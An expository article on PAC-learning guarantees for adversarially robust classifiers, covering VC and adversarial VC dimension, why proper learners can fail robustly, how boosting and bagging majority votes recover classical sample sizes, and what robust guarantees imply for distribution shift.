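# PAC-learning guarantees for adversarially robust classifiers, and what they say about distribution shift

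## What a PAC guarantee promises, with and without an adversary

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical framework for calculating how many examples a learning algorithm needs. It grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1970s and by Leslie Valiant in 1984. A PAC theorem gives a number of training examples that is enough for a classifier, with high probability, to make few mistakes on future examples from the same source. A later branch of the theory adds an adversary who may alter each future example slightly, for instance by changing an image's pixels too little for anyone to notice. Researchers began studying this variant after finding, around 2013, that neural networks with excellent accuracy on ordinary images fail on images altered in this way.

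Both versions assume that training and future examples come from the same distribution. In practice they often don't, a mismatch called distribution shift. An adversary who alters test inputs closely resembles a source of shift, but how far a guarantee against the adversary also covers shift depends on the exact definitions.

### The ordinary guarantee

Let x be an input and y its label, 0 or 1. The training distribution P is the unknown distribution of labelled pairs (x, y), and the learner receives m pairs, each an independent draw from P. The error of a classifier h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw:

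err(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from P.

A PAC guarantee is relative to a hypothesis class H, a fixed set of classifiers such as all neural networks of one architecture. In the realizable case, some member of H has zero error, and the learner succeeds if its output has error at most ε, the accuracy parameter. The agnostic case drops that assumption, and the learner succeeds if its output has error at most ε above that of the best member of H. In both cases the learner may fail with probability at most δ, because a random sample can be unrepresentative. H is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ, a single finite sample size m suffices for every distribution P. The most obvious learner is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the member of H with the fewest mistakes on the training data.

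Here is a small example. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and H contains 1,000 threshold rules with cut-offs 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. The rule with cut-off a outputs 1 when x < a and 0 otherwise. Suppose one of these rules is exactly right, and set ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Karlin (2017), in *Algorithms and Uncertainty*, a set of lecture notes, gives the standard argument for any finite class:

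1. Take a bad rule, one with error above ε. Each training example exposes it with probability above ε, so it gets through m independent examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets through is at most |H|e^(−εm).
3. This is at most δ once m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With the numbers above, the bound is (6.91 + 4.61)/0.05, or 231 examples after rounding up. Any particular bad rule then has less than one chance in 100,000 of fitting every example, and there are at most 1,000 such rules. The size of the class has little effect on the bound, since a million rules instead of a thousand would raise it only to 369 examples.

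The assumption about future data enters in step 1. The probability that a training example exposes a bad rule equals the rule's error in use only because both are probabilities under P. If the test distribution Q, from which inputs in use are drawn, differs from P, the equality no longer holds. For example, suppose the inputs under P are spread evenly over the interval, the true cut-off is 0.60 and the learner returns 0.64. The rule errs only on inputs between 0.60 and 0.64, so its error under P is 0.04 and the guarantee holds. If every input under Q falls in that gap, the same rule is always wrong. Nothing in the 231 examples rules this out, and a larger sample would only narrow the gap. Karlin remarks that PAC learning can avoid assumptions about what the distribution looks like because it uses the same distribution for training and testing.

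The agnostic case requires more examples. There is no perfect rule to find, so the learner has to compare error rates and can no longer eliminate a candidate after one mistake. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of independent draws strays from its mean, shows that (1/(2ε²)) ln(2|H|/δ) examples bring every rule's training error within ε of its true error. For the 1,000 thresholds, that is 2,442 examples. The rule ERM picks can still be 2ε worse than the best rule, because its training error can be ε too low while the best rule's is ε too high. Guaranteeing a true error within 0.05 of the best rule's by this argument therefore takes a tolerance of 0.025 and 9,765 examples.

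### Infinite classes and the classical rates

The counting argument gives no bound when H is infinite, and its bound can be larger than necessary even when H is finite. Allowing every real number as a cut-off makes the class infinite but learning no harder. ERM has error above ε only if the sample contains no points in the stretch of probability ε just to the left of the true cut-off, or none in the one just to the right. A direct calculation then gives ln(2/δ)/ε, or 106 examples for the same ε and δ, compared with the 231 that the counting argument gives for only a thousand of these rules.

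The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the measure that replaces |H|. A class shatters a set of points if its members produce every possible labelling of them, and the VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds can shatter any single point but not two, because no threshold rule gives 0 to the smaller number and 1 to the larger, so d = 1. Intervals, which output 1 inside and 0 outside, can label two points in all four ways. They cannot shatter three, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, so d = 2. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have d = 4. In these cases d equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this is not true in general. For example, a class of sine-wave classifiers with a single frequency parameter has infinite VC dimension.

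A class of finite VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)^d distinct labellings of m points when m > d, out of 2^m possible ones. For thresholds the count is m + 1. The logarithm of the number of labellings replaces ln|H| in the earlier bound. If d is infinite, the class is not PAC-learnable, because for every m it shatters some set of 2m points, and the labels of the m points the learner has seen carry no information about the labels of the rest.

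Up to constant factors, the best achievable sample sizes are

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case, and (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case.

People usually shorten these to d/ε and d/ε², so halving the target error doubles the data needed in the realizable case and quadruples it in the agnostic case. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) review the history of these rates in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. ERM reaches the agnostic rate. In the realizable case, it can need an extra factor of ln(1/ε) on the d term, and so can any other learner that must output a member of H, called a proper learner. An improper learner may output anything, such as a majority vote of several members that is not itself in H. Hanneke (2015) used an improper learner to remove the extra factor in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*. Bagging, which trains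 on resampled copies of the data and takes a vote, also reaches the optimal rate. Without an adversary, then, requiring the learner to be proper increases the data needed by at most a logarithmic factor.

The required sample grows like 1/ε² in the worst case, and noisy labels can be part of the reason. Ben-David and colleagues study problems where every input has one fixed label but no member of H gets them all right. If no two members of H disagree on more than K inputs, the required sample grows like 1/ε again, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on K and d. If no such K exists, it can still grow like 1/ε².

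### Adding the adversary

The robust version changes what counts as a mistake. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, give each input x a perturbation set U(x), which contains the inputs that an adversary may substitute for x. For images a common choice is every image that differs from x by at most 8/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. The robust error of h is

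R(h) = Pr[h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

An example counts as an error if the classifier mislabels any point in U(x). If U(x) contains only x, R is the ordinary error. The definitions of learnability are the same as before, with R in place of err. In the agnostic case, the learner must come within ε of the lowest robust error in H. The realizable case assumes that some member of H has zero *robust* error, which is a much stronger assumption than zero ordinary error.

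The counterpart of ERM is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which counts a training example as an error if any permitted perturbation of it is misclassified, and picks the member of H with the fewest errors. Nobody can search all of U(x) exactly for a neural network, so practitioners use adversarial training, in which they run an attack that searches for a damaging perturbation of each training image and then train on what it finds. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) treats RERM as the formal version of adversarial training. But RERM assumes a perfect attack, so theorems about it describe an idealized form of what practitioners do.

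For finite classes, the earlier proof works almost unchanged. A rule is bad if its robust error exceeds ε, and each training example reveals a mistake by a given bad rule with probability above ε, provided that the learner checks all of U(x). So 231 examples are still enough for 1,000 thresholds with an adversary, if one of the thresholds has zero robust error. Infinite classes are harder because a small VC dimension limits the patterns of ordinary mistakes on a sample but not the patterns of robust mistakes. Montasser and colleagues use this difference to build a class with d = 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, while *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) shows that improper learners need no more data than the classical rates.

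Here the adversary acts only at test time. The learner trains on clean draws from P and knows U in advance. Corrupted training data are a separate problem, and Montasser and colleagues carefully distinguish the two. Security researchers call the test-time attack evasion and the training-time attack poisoning. Tolerance of one does not imply tolerance of the other. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, construct problems with inputs of dimension n in which an attacker first deletes a 1/n^10 fraction of the training examples, without adding or mislabelling any. A later evasion attack can then succeed on almost every input.

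### Whose label does a perturbed point carry?

The definition of R(h) compares h(z) with y, the label of the original x, so it assumes that a perturbation never changes the correct label. This is reasonable for small changes to photographs, since a picture of a cat with every pixel off by 8/255 is still a picture of a cat, but it need not hold in general. The alternative is to compare h(z) with c(z), where c is the true labelling rule. Diochnos and colleagues call the resulting risk the error-region risk and the usual version the corrupted-input risk. The two agree whenever no permitted perturbation crosses a true class boundary.

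For a threshold classifier, suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, the true cut-off is 0.60, and the adversary can move any input by up to 0.02.

| Cut-off of the rule | Ordinary error | Robust error, original label | Robust error, own true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (the true rule) | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Under the original-label definition, the true rule has robust error 0.04, because the adversary can push any input within 0.02 of the cut-off across it. No other threshold does better. The problem is therefore realizable in the ordinary sense but agnostic in the robust sense, and it would become robustly realizable only if P left a gap around 0.60. Neither definition is uniformly stricter, because the original-label definition gives a higher error than the other for the true rule and a lower error for its neighbour.

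In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) give an extreme example using parity rules, whose output depends on whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even. Flipping one of these bits always changes the correct label, so if the adversary may flip a single bit, the true rule has original-label robust error 1. They also point out that when the perturbation set is large enough in a bounded space, only a constant rule can have zero robust error of this kind. For these reasons they prefer own-label scoring, although under it the learner cannot compute even its training loss without knowing the true labels of points outside the training set.

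Own-label scoring also makes learning far harder. Gourdeau and colleagues prove this with "dictators", rules that copy one input bit. Suppose the first two bits are always equal under P. No sample can then distinguish "copy bit one" from "copy bit two", which doesn't matter without an adversary because both rules have zero error. If an adversary flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree on the altered input, so any classifier is wrong under at least one of them. For at least one of the two possible truths, the classifier's expected robust error is therefore 1/2 or more, however large the sample. P gives the altered input zero probability and the training data contain no information about its label, a problem that a learner also faces when the test distribution shifts.

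This example is still hard when robust error is measured against the original label. Flipping the bit a dictator copies flips its output, so every dictator has robust error 1. An agnostic guarantee relative to the best dictator is then trivially true and useless, because the benchmark itself has error 1. Any agnostic robust bound stated without a value for the best robust error in H can have the same problem, though it is harder to notice.

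The choice of definition explains some results that otherwise look contradictory. With own-label scoring, Gourdeau and colleagues show that only trivial classes on bit strings are learnable from polynomially many examples for every distribution, even if the adversary can flip only one bit. Diochnos and colleagues find that linear classifiers on Gaussian data can need exponentially many examples in the dimension, even when the perturbations are small relative to the inputs. The seven earlier PAC analyses that Diochnos and colleagues cite all score by the original label, as do Hanneke and Shaeiri. The prospects for learning are much better under that definition, but the theorems assume that the perturbation doesn't change the label.

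### Four ways for the test distribution to differ

Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q, and researchers call test data under shift out-of-distribution. The label covers quite different events. Four of them come up repeatedly, here with a classifier that looks for a disease in medical scans:

- Changed inputs, which Montasser's thesis calls covariate shift. The hospital buys a new scanner and the images come out grainier, but the correct diagnosis for any given image stays the same.
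- Changed group proportions. Children were 10% of the patients in the training data and are 50% at a new clinic, while scans and diagnoses within each age group look as they did before.
- Changed label frequencies. An outbreak raises the share of sick patients from 1% to 20%, though the scans of sick people, and those of healthy people, look the same as ever.
- Changed labelling rule. Doctors revise the definition of the disease, and a scan that used to count as healthy now counts as sick.

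A classifier with low error under P can have high error after any of these changes. A change in group proportions is the simplest example, because it can raise the error even if no image is unfamiliar. If the classifier errs on 1% of adults and 20% of children, its error is 2.9% when one patient in ten is a child and 10.5% when one in two is. The original guarantee was correct, but it applied to the average error under the original proportions.

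An adversary that moves inputs within a perturbation set also turns P into a different distribution, so a robust guarantee must cover some shifts. Which shifts it covers depends on what the adversary may do. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, equate robust error with the worst ordinary error over certain distributions close to P. In their formulation, the adversary moves inputs within each class and leaves the label frequencies unchanged. A new scanner might amount to a small movement of every image. An outbreak changes the label frequencies without moving any image, and a revised definition violates the assumption that labels stay fixed. Which of the four changes does a robust guarantee cover, and how large can each be?

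## A simple class that no proper learner can learn robustly

A robust guarantee can cover a shift only if some learner achieves it. Researchers first tried to show that RERM does by using uniform convergence, the standard tool for analyzing ERM. Uniform convergence means that all members of H simultaneously have training errors close to their true errors. A finite VC dimension guarantees this for ordinary error but not for robust error. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues used this difference to build a class that no proper learner can learn robustly. They also found an improper learner that robustly learns every class of finite VC dimension.

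### Counting patterns of robust mistakes

Uniform convergence of robust error depends on how many different patterns of robust mistakes the members of H can make on a sample. *PAC-learning in the presence of adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) measures this with the adversarial VC dimension D, the largest number of labelled examples on which the members of H produce every possible pattern of robust mistakes. If D is finite, RERM learns H robustly, and the sample size is the classical agnostic rate with D in place of d, up to a logarithmic factor.

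For some classes, D is no larger than d. Halfspaces are classifiers with a flat boundary, such as a line in the plane, and in n dimensions they have d = n + 1. Cullina and colleagues proved that D is also n + 1 if the adversary can move each input anywhere within a ball or cube around it. Their proof uses the distance from each example to the boundary, counted as negative if the example is on the wrong side. The classifier makes a robust mistake when this distance is no greater than the distance the adversary can move the input. For any fixed set of examples, the distances to the boundary lie in a linear space of at most n + 1 dimensions, which is too small to allow every pattern of mistakes on n + 2 examples. D can also be smaller than d. For example, if the adversary can change one feature without limit, D falls by one because a robust classifier can't use that feature.

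For other classes D is much larger. Let the inputs be pairs of whole numbers, and let each member of H output 1 at one special point and 0 everywhere else. No member outputs 1 at two points, so d = 1. Now let the adversary change each coordinate by at most 1, and take the examples (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both with label 0. A classifier makes a robust mistake on either example if the adversary can move that example to the classifier's special point. The adversary can reach (0, 0) from both examples, (0, 1) only from (−1, 1), (1, 0) only from (1, −1), and (1, 1) from neither. Classifiers with these four special points therefore produce all four possible patterns of robust mistakes on the two examples, so D is at least 2. The same construction in n dimensions gives D ≥ n while d stays at 1.

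A large D does not by itself make learning hard. Here, the classifier with special point (1, 1) does at least as well on the two examples as the other three classifiers, whatever the labels are, so a learner can choose it without seeing any data. Cullina and colleagues therefore left open whether an adversary can ever increase the sample size that a class requires.

If every perturbation set contains at most k points, D is finite whenever d is. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022) study this case in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, and Montasser's thesis credits them with the bound that D is at most of order d log k. To prove that D is finite, we replace each of m examples with its perturbations, which gives at most mk points. A classifier's labels on these points determine its robust mistakes, so there are at most as many patterns of robust mistakes as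 labellings of the points. For d = 1, there are at most mk + 1 labellings. Producing all 2^m patterns therefore requires 2^m ≤ mk + 1, so m is at most 13 when k is a thousand and at most 24 when k is a million.

Perturbation sets used in practice are much larger. In a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, each of the 3,072 brightness values can typically take 17 values within 8/255 of the original. So k = 17^3072, and its base-2 logarithm is about 12,600. This bound therefore allows a sample thousands of times larger than the classical one. If the inputs are real numbers, k is infinite and the bound gives no information.

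### Eight classifiers with hidden mistakes

Montasser and colleagues built a different class in which D can be far larger than d, and theirs can be made hard to learn. They start from points whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For a version with three points, take the numbers 0, 10 and 20, all with true label 1, and let the adversary move any input by at most 1. The class contains one classifier for each string of three bits. Each classifier outputs 1 almost everywhere, including at 0, 10 and 20 themselves. But for every 1 in its bit string, it outputs 0 at a single location in the corresponding perturbation set. No two classifiers share such a location. Here is one way to place these hidden mistakes:

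| Bit string | Outputs 0 only at | Robust mistakes on |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | nowhere | none |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 010 | 10.1 | 10 |
| 001 | 20.1 | 20 |
| 110 | 0.2 and 10.2 | 0 and 10 |
| 101 | 0.3 and 20.2 | 0 and 20 |
| 011 | 10.3 and 20.3 | 10 and 20 |
| 111 | 0.4, 10.4 and 20.4 | 0, 10 and 20 |

The VC dimension is 1 because no two inputs can receive all four labellings. If either input is not among the twelve locations in the table, every classifier outputs 1 there. If both belong to the same classifier, such as 0.2 and 10.2, they always receive equal labels. If they belong to different classifiers, such as 0.1 and 10.1, no classifier outputs 0 at both.

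Each bit string is also the pattern of robust mistakes that its classifier makes on 0, 10 and 20. The class contains a classifier for each of the eight strings, so D is at least 3. With m points instead of three, the same construction gives 2^m classifiers and D ≥ m, while d is still 1. Each perturbation set then has to contain 2^(m−1) hidden mistakes, so D grows like log k. For d = 1, the bound for finite perturbation sets is therefore tight up to a constant factor.

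Without an adversary, the choice among the eight classifiers wouldn't matter, because they all label 0, 10 and 20 correctly. The hidden mistakes are at inputs with zero probability under P. RERM checks the whole perturbation set of each training example, so it can find mistakes near those examples, but not near points outside the training sample.

### Why every proper learner fails

The class is still easy to learn, because 000 makes no robust mistakes. Montasser and colleagues make it hard by removing the classifiers that make too few. The three-point version keeps only 100, 010 and 001, each of which has exactly one hidden mistake. Suppose P is uniform over two of the three points, and the learner isn't told which two. The problem is realizable, because the classifier whose mistake lies near the remaining point has zero robust error.

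Suppose the learner sees a single example, the point 0. It can rule out 100 by inspecting the perturbations of 0, but it can't tell whether the other point of P is 10 or 20, and a proper learner has to return a member of the class. If it returns 010 and the other point is 10, the robust error is 1/2. If P is chosen at random from the possible pairs, either of the two remaining classifiers has this error half the time, so the learner's average robust error is 1/4, and returning 100 would be worse.

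The general version gives the learner m examples:

1. Take 3m points with separate perturbation sets, and keep only the classifiers with exactly m hidden mistakes, each near a different point.
2. Let P be uniform over 2m of the points. Some member has all its mistakes near the other m points, so its robust error is zero.
3. After m examples, the learner has seen at most half of P's points. The best a proper learner can do is to return a classifier whose m mistakes are all near unseen points. If P is a random choice among the possibilities, each unseen point belongs to P with probability at least 1/2.
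4. On average, at least m/2 of the mistakes therefore fall near P's 2m points, which makes the average robust error at least 1/4. For any given learner, at least one specific P must produce an average this high.

Robust error can't exceed 1, so if it averages 1/4, it must exceed 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues state the result in this form.

So far the class depends on m, and each such class is finite, so RERM can learn it from a larger sample. For m = 1,000, the finite-class bound with ε = 1/8 and δ = 1/7 gives about 15,300 examples. To rule out every sample size, Montasser and colleagues combine the classes for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on into one infinite class. Each gets its own block of 3m points, far from the other blocks, and its classifiers output the wrong label at the central points of all other blocks. If P lies in one block, the classifiers made for other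 blocks have robust error 1, so adding them doesn't help the learner. The VC dimension remains 1, partly because no classifier is correct at central points from two different blocks, so no such pair can receive all four labellings.

For every sample size m, some distribution on the block for m defeats a proper learner that has only m examples. PAC learnability requires one finite sample size that works for every P, so no proper learner can meet it here. RERM still succeeds on each of these hard distributions once the sample includes all 2m points, but knowing only that d = 1 is not enough to determine in advance how much data that will take.

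The adversary in this construction is ordinary, since each perturbation set can be a ball of fixed radius. The difficulty comes from the class H and from the requirement to return one of its members. A majority vote of any three classifiers from the correct block avoids this difficulty, but the vote is not in H. The three classifiers make their mistakes on different perturbations, so at most one is wrong on any given perturbation, and the vote is correct on every perturbation of every point in the block.

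### The improper learner

In other classes the members' mistakes may overlap, and the learner has to find classifiers whose vote is correct. Montasser and colleagues do this with boosting, which repeatedly trains classifiers on the points that earlier ones got wrong and then combines them in a vote. The number of examples their method needs depends on both d and the dual VC dimension d*.

The dual VC dimension d* reverses the roles of classifiers and inputs. It is the largest number of classifiers for which every pattern of outputs occurs at some input. Thresholds have d* = 1. For example, two thresholds with cut-offs 0.3 and 0.6 both output 1 at 0.1, only the second does at 0.4, and neither does at 0.8, but no input makes only the first output 1. Intervals have d* = 2. Two overlapping intervals can produce all four patterns, but three intervals have six endpoints, which divide the line into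 at most seven pieces, too few for all eight patterns. In general, d* is less than 2^(d+1), and some classes attain the largest value this allows, which is 2,047 for d = 10. For halfspaces and many other natural classes, d* is close to d, or at most polynomial in it.

Assume that some member of H has zero robust error. The learner starts from m training examples and proceeds as follows:

1. It runs RERM on every subset of n training examples, where n is a constant multiple of d. The resulting classifiers are the candidates for the vote. Each is correct on all perturbations of the n examples in its own subset.
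2. It builds an inflated sample, which contains every permitted perturbation of every training example, each with the original label. This sample may be infinite. But if every candidate is right on both of two perturbed points or wrong on both, the learner needs to keep only one of them. There are finitely many candidates, and d* limits how many patterns of right and wrong answers remain.
3. It puts weights on the remaining points and looks for a candidate whose weighted error is below 1/3. One always exists. By ordinary PAC theory, some set of at most n of these points is so informative that any member of H that fits it has weighted error below 1/3. Those points are perturbations of at most n training examples, and RERM run on those examples fits them all.
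4. It raises the weight of the points that this candidate gets wrong, finds another candidate, and repeats. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are correct at every point of the inflated sample. Their majority vote then has zero robust training error.
5. It shortens the list of voters. A random selection of order d* of them is large enough to keep the share of correct votes within 1/18 of its old value at every input simultaneously. Since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, the smaller group still has a correct majority at every point.

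Zero robust training error was not enough for a proper learner, so the proof needs a further argument to show that the vote also works on future examples. This is the compression argument. The final vote has of order d* voters, and each is the output of RERM on of order d examples. Anyone who has those examples, s in total, can reconstruct the whole vote. The other m − s training examples then act as a test set. For any fixed choice of s examples, a vote with robust error above ε gets through the test without a robust mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−s). There are at most m^s choices, so the reasoning for finite classes applies with m^s in place of |H|. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error is at most

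(s ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − s).

For instance, if 100 of 100,000 training examples determine the vote, its robust error is at most 1.2% with 99% probability. This argument does not involve D, which is why the learner can succeed where uniform convergence fails.

Because s is of order d × d*, the required sample size is about d × d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors. For the class that no proper learner can learn robustly, d = 1 and d* is at most 3, so the bound is small. In the agnostic case, Montasser and colleagues find the largest part of the training sample on which some member of H makes no robust mistakes, then apply boosting to that part. This raises the sample size to about d × d*/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

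In the worst case, d* can be exponential in d, which makes the bound much larger. Montasser (2026, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*) and Hanneke and Shaeiri later removed the factor d* from the realizable sample size. The 2019 method is also far too slow for practical use. It makes on the order of m^d calls to RERM, or about 10^15 for m = 1,000 examples and d = 5, and boosting needs time and memory of order m^(d × d*).

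Every class of finite VC dimension is therefore robustly learnable, whatever the perturbation sets, but so are some classes of infinite VC dimension. Let H contain every classifier on an infinite set of inputs, and let the adversary replace any input with any other. H has infinite VC dimension and is not learnable in the ordinary sense. But with this adversary, only the two constant classifiers can have robust error below 1, and in the realizable case one example shows which of them is correct. How hard a class is to learn robustly therefore depends on the adversary as well as the class.

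### What the counterexample implies for adversarial training

Even with a perfect attack and perfect optimization, zero robust training error does not guarantee low robust error for every class with small d. Changing the loss function, adding a complexity penalty or selecting among trained models with held-out data cannot provide that guarantee, because the theorem covers every procedure that returns a member of H. A proof that adversarial training works must therefore use some property of the particular class, adversary or distribution. Halfspaces and small finite perturbation sets both have properties that suffice.

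The theorem concerns an artificial class, so it does not show that adversarial training fails for neural networks. The classifiers in this class are wrong only at isolated points, placed so that no two classifiers in a block share one. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any class of networks of practical interest has a similar gap between proper and improper learners. Trained networks often have much higher robust error on test images than on training images. That is consistent with the theorem, but a training set that is too small could also cause it.

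The theorem can't apply literally to networks on a computer, because their parameters have finite precision. A network with ten million 32-bit parameters belongs to a finite class, so RERM can learn it robustly from a finite sample if some setting of the parameters has zero robust error. The finite-class bound for ε = 0.05 is about 4.4 billion examples, which is too large to be of much use. Given the counterexample, the danger for such a class is that it may need far more examples than d suggests.

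Montasser and colleagues concluded that researchers should consider improper methods such as bagging and other ensembles. A vote of several adversarially trained networks is improper if no single network of the same architecture computes the same function.

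## How majority votes restore the ordinary sample size

In August 2026, Montasser published a proof that, in the realizable case, a majority vote of RERM classifiers needs no more data than ordinary learning, apart from constant factors. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri independently published a proof for both the realizable and agnostic cases. The classical sample sizes, of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case and (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case, are enough for every class of finite VC dimension and all perturbation sets. No learner can improve on these sizes against every adversary, because an adversary with U(x) = {x} can't change the input, and the classical lower bounds then apply. The boosting method from 2019 needed about d* times as many examples.

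### Voting over random subsets

Both papers use forms of bagging. Hanneke and Shaeiri call theirs binomial bagging. In the realizable case it has two steps:

1. Run RERM on each of the 2^m subsets of the m training examples. Each run returns a member of H that is right on every perturbation of every example in its subset.
2. To classify an input, let all 2^m classifiers vote and output the majority label.

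Picking one of these subsets at random is the same as keeping each example independently with probability 1/2. The size of the subset therefore follows a binomial distribution, which explains the name. Running RERM on all 2^m subsets is infeasible, but a modest random selection of them gives nearly the same vote.

The proof counts leave-one-out mistakes. Remove one of m examples, form the vote from the other m − 1, and check whether the vote is right on every perturbation of the removed example. Repeat this for each example in turn, and let q be the number of failures. Since all m examples are independent draws from P, the removed example is as good as a fresh test example. The expected robust error of a vote trained on m − 1 examples is therefore the average of q/m. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q is at most 60d for every sample that some member of H classifies robustly:

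1. For each of the q failures, choose one perturbation on which the vote was wrong. These q points, the witnesses, stay fixed for the rest of the proof.
2. Half of all 2^m subsets omit a given example, and the classifiers from these subsets formed the vote that failed on it. At least half of them must have been wrong at the witness. So at least a quarter of all subsets give a classifier that is wrong there.
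3. This holds for every witness, so a classifier from a random subset is wrong at q/4 witnesses or more on average. No classifier is wrong at more than q of them. The average can only be this high if at least 1/16 of the subsets give classifiers that are wrong at q/5 witnesses or more.
4. Sauer's lemma, the bound on labellings behind the classical rates, applies to the witnesses because they are fixed points. When q > d, the members of H produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of right and wrong answers on them. So a single pattern, with at least q/5 wrong answers, comes from at least one in every 16(eq/d)^d subsets.
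5. A classifier is right on all perturbations of the examples it was trained on. If it is wrong at a witness, its subset must have omitted the corresponding example. Every subset behind the pattern in step 4 therefore omits the same q/5 or more examples, and at most one in every 2^(q/5) subsets does so.
6. Steps 4 and 5 can both hold only if 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d. The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, and the inequality fails for every q above 60d.

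For example, suppose d = 10 and q = 600. By step 4, some pattern must come from at least a 2^-78 fraction of the subsets. By step 5, it can come from at most a 2^-120 fraction, so 600 failures are impossible.

For d = 10, an expected robust error of 0.05 therefore takes about 600/0.05 = 12,000 examples. The constant 60 has to work for every d and is larger than necessary here. With d = 10 the inequality already fails at q = 350, which reduces the number to 7,000. Without an adversary, 200 examples are enough, because a method from 1994 makes at most d leave-one-out mistakes, as Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) recall in *Adversarially Robust Learning*. The robust and ordinary rates agree only up to a constant, which the proof allows to be large. It is unclear how much of the gap between 200 and 7,000 is real and how much comes from loose counting.

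The bound so far applies to the average over training samples. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri form a vote from the first t examples for every t between m/4 and m − 1, then take the majority of these votes. If the final majority is wrong on some perturbation, at least half of the votes are wrong on it. The final robust error is therefore at most twice the average robust error of the votes, which is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/m with probability 1 − δ.

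### Why a vote succeeds where one RERM fails

To fool a majority vote, an adversary needs one perturbation that fools at least half of the classifiers, whereas against a single classifier it can look for any perturbation that fools that classifier.

The class with hidden mistakes, which no proper learner can learn, shows how much this matters. Take a single block of 3,000 points as the class, so that each classifier has hidden mistakes near 1,000 of them and no two classifiers share a location. For any proper learner with 1,000 examples, some P gives an average robust error of at least 1/4. For the vote, the leave-one-out count on 1,001 examples is short:

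- The vote can be wrong at a location only if at least half of its classifiers are the one classifier h with a mistake there. At least a quarter of all subsets of the 1,001 examples must then return h.
- A subset can't return h if it contains an example near which h has a mistake. If h had mistakes near three of the examples, at most 1/8 of the subsets could return it. So each such h causes at most two failures.
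- There are at most three such classifiers. Four would account for all the subsets, but the full set of 1,001 examples returns a classifier with no mistakes near any of them.

The vote therefore fails on at most six of the 1,001 examples, and its expected robust error is below 0.6%. Each of its classifiers may be as bad as the one a proper learner would return.

Montasser expresses the same idea as a change in the order of two operations. Let f_S be the RERM classifier trained on a random sample S of n examples. For a test example (x, y), compare two quantities:

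- the probability, over samples, that f_S is wrong *somewhere* in U(x);
- the largest probability, over points z in U(x), that f_S is wrong *at z*.

The chance that a single classifier is fooled by its own worst perturbation can stay large for every n. The largest share of classifiers that any one perturbation fools, averaged over test examples, is of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. For each x, let φ(x) be the perturbation that fools the largest share of classifiers. This choice depends on P and on the RERM procedure but not on any particular sample. Replacing every x by φ(x) gives an ordinary learning problem whose VC dimension is still at most d, and f_S fits its perturbed training data perfectly, so the classical bounds apply. The argument doesn't work for a single classifier's worst perturbation, because that perturbation changes with the sample and no fixed φ can capture it.

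For some classes, the learner can return a member of H after all. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the projection number k, which is the smallest whole number, at least 2, such that for any finite collection of members of H, some member of H agrees with their majority vote at every point where fewer than 1/k of them dissent. If k is finite, a proper learner needs about (k d ln k + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, with or without an adversary. Thresholds have k = 2, because a majority vote of thresholds is itself a threshold, placed at the median cut-off. The infinite class with hidden mistakes has no finite k, because if it did, a proper learner would succeed on it.

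### When no member of H is perfect

In the agnostic case, RERM may be wrong even on examples in its own subset, so step 5 of the proof fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri change the method by keeping the share of classifiers that vote for label 1, which they call the score, and learning from data how high the score must be for the output to be 1. The learner divides the sample into thirds. It computes a score from the first t examples, for every t from one third of the sample to just under two thirds, and averages these scores. It uses the last third to choose the cut-off with the fewest robust mistakes.

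The analysis compares the examples that a subset keeps with those it omits. On the kept examples, the RERM classifier makes no more robust mistakes than the best member of H. On the omitted ones, it may do worse, but the witnesses are again fixed points, so the VC dimension limits the difference. This difference can grow like the square root of the sample size. To control it, the proof uses a small allowance α, which the learner does not use, and counts only the leave-one-out loss above α on each example. The total is then at most r + Cd/α, where r is the number of robust mistakes that the best member makes on the sample and C is a constant.

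If R* is the lowest robust error in H, the final guarantee is a robust error of at most

R* + C(√(R*(d + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d + ln(1/δ))/m).

The square-root term shrinks as R* does and vanishes when R* = 0, leaving the realizable rate. With d = 10, δ = 0.01 and m = 10,000, the expression in brackets is about 0.005 if R* = 0.01 and about 0.029 if R* = 0.5. A problem with a nearly perfect robust classifier therefore needs far fewer samples than the worst-case rate of 1/ε² suggests.

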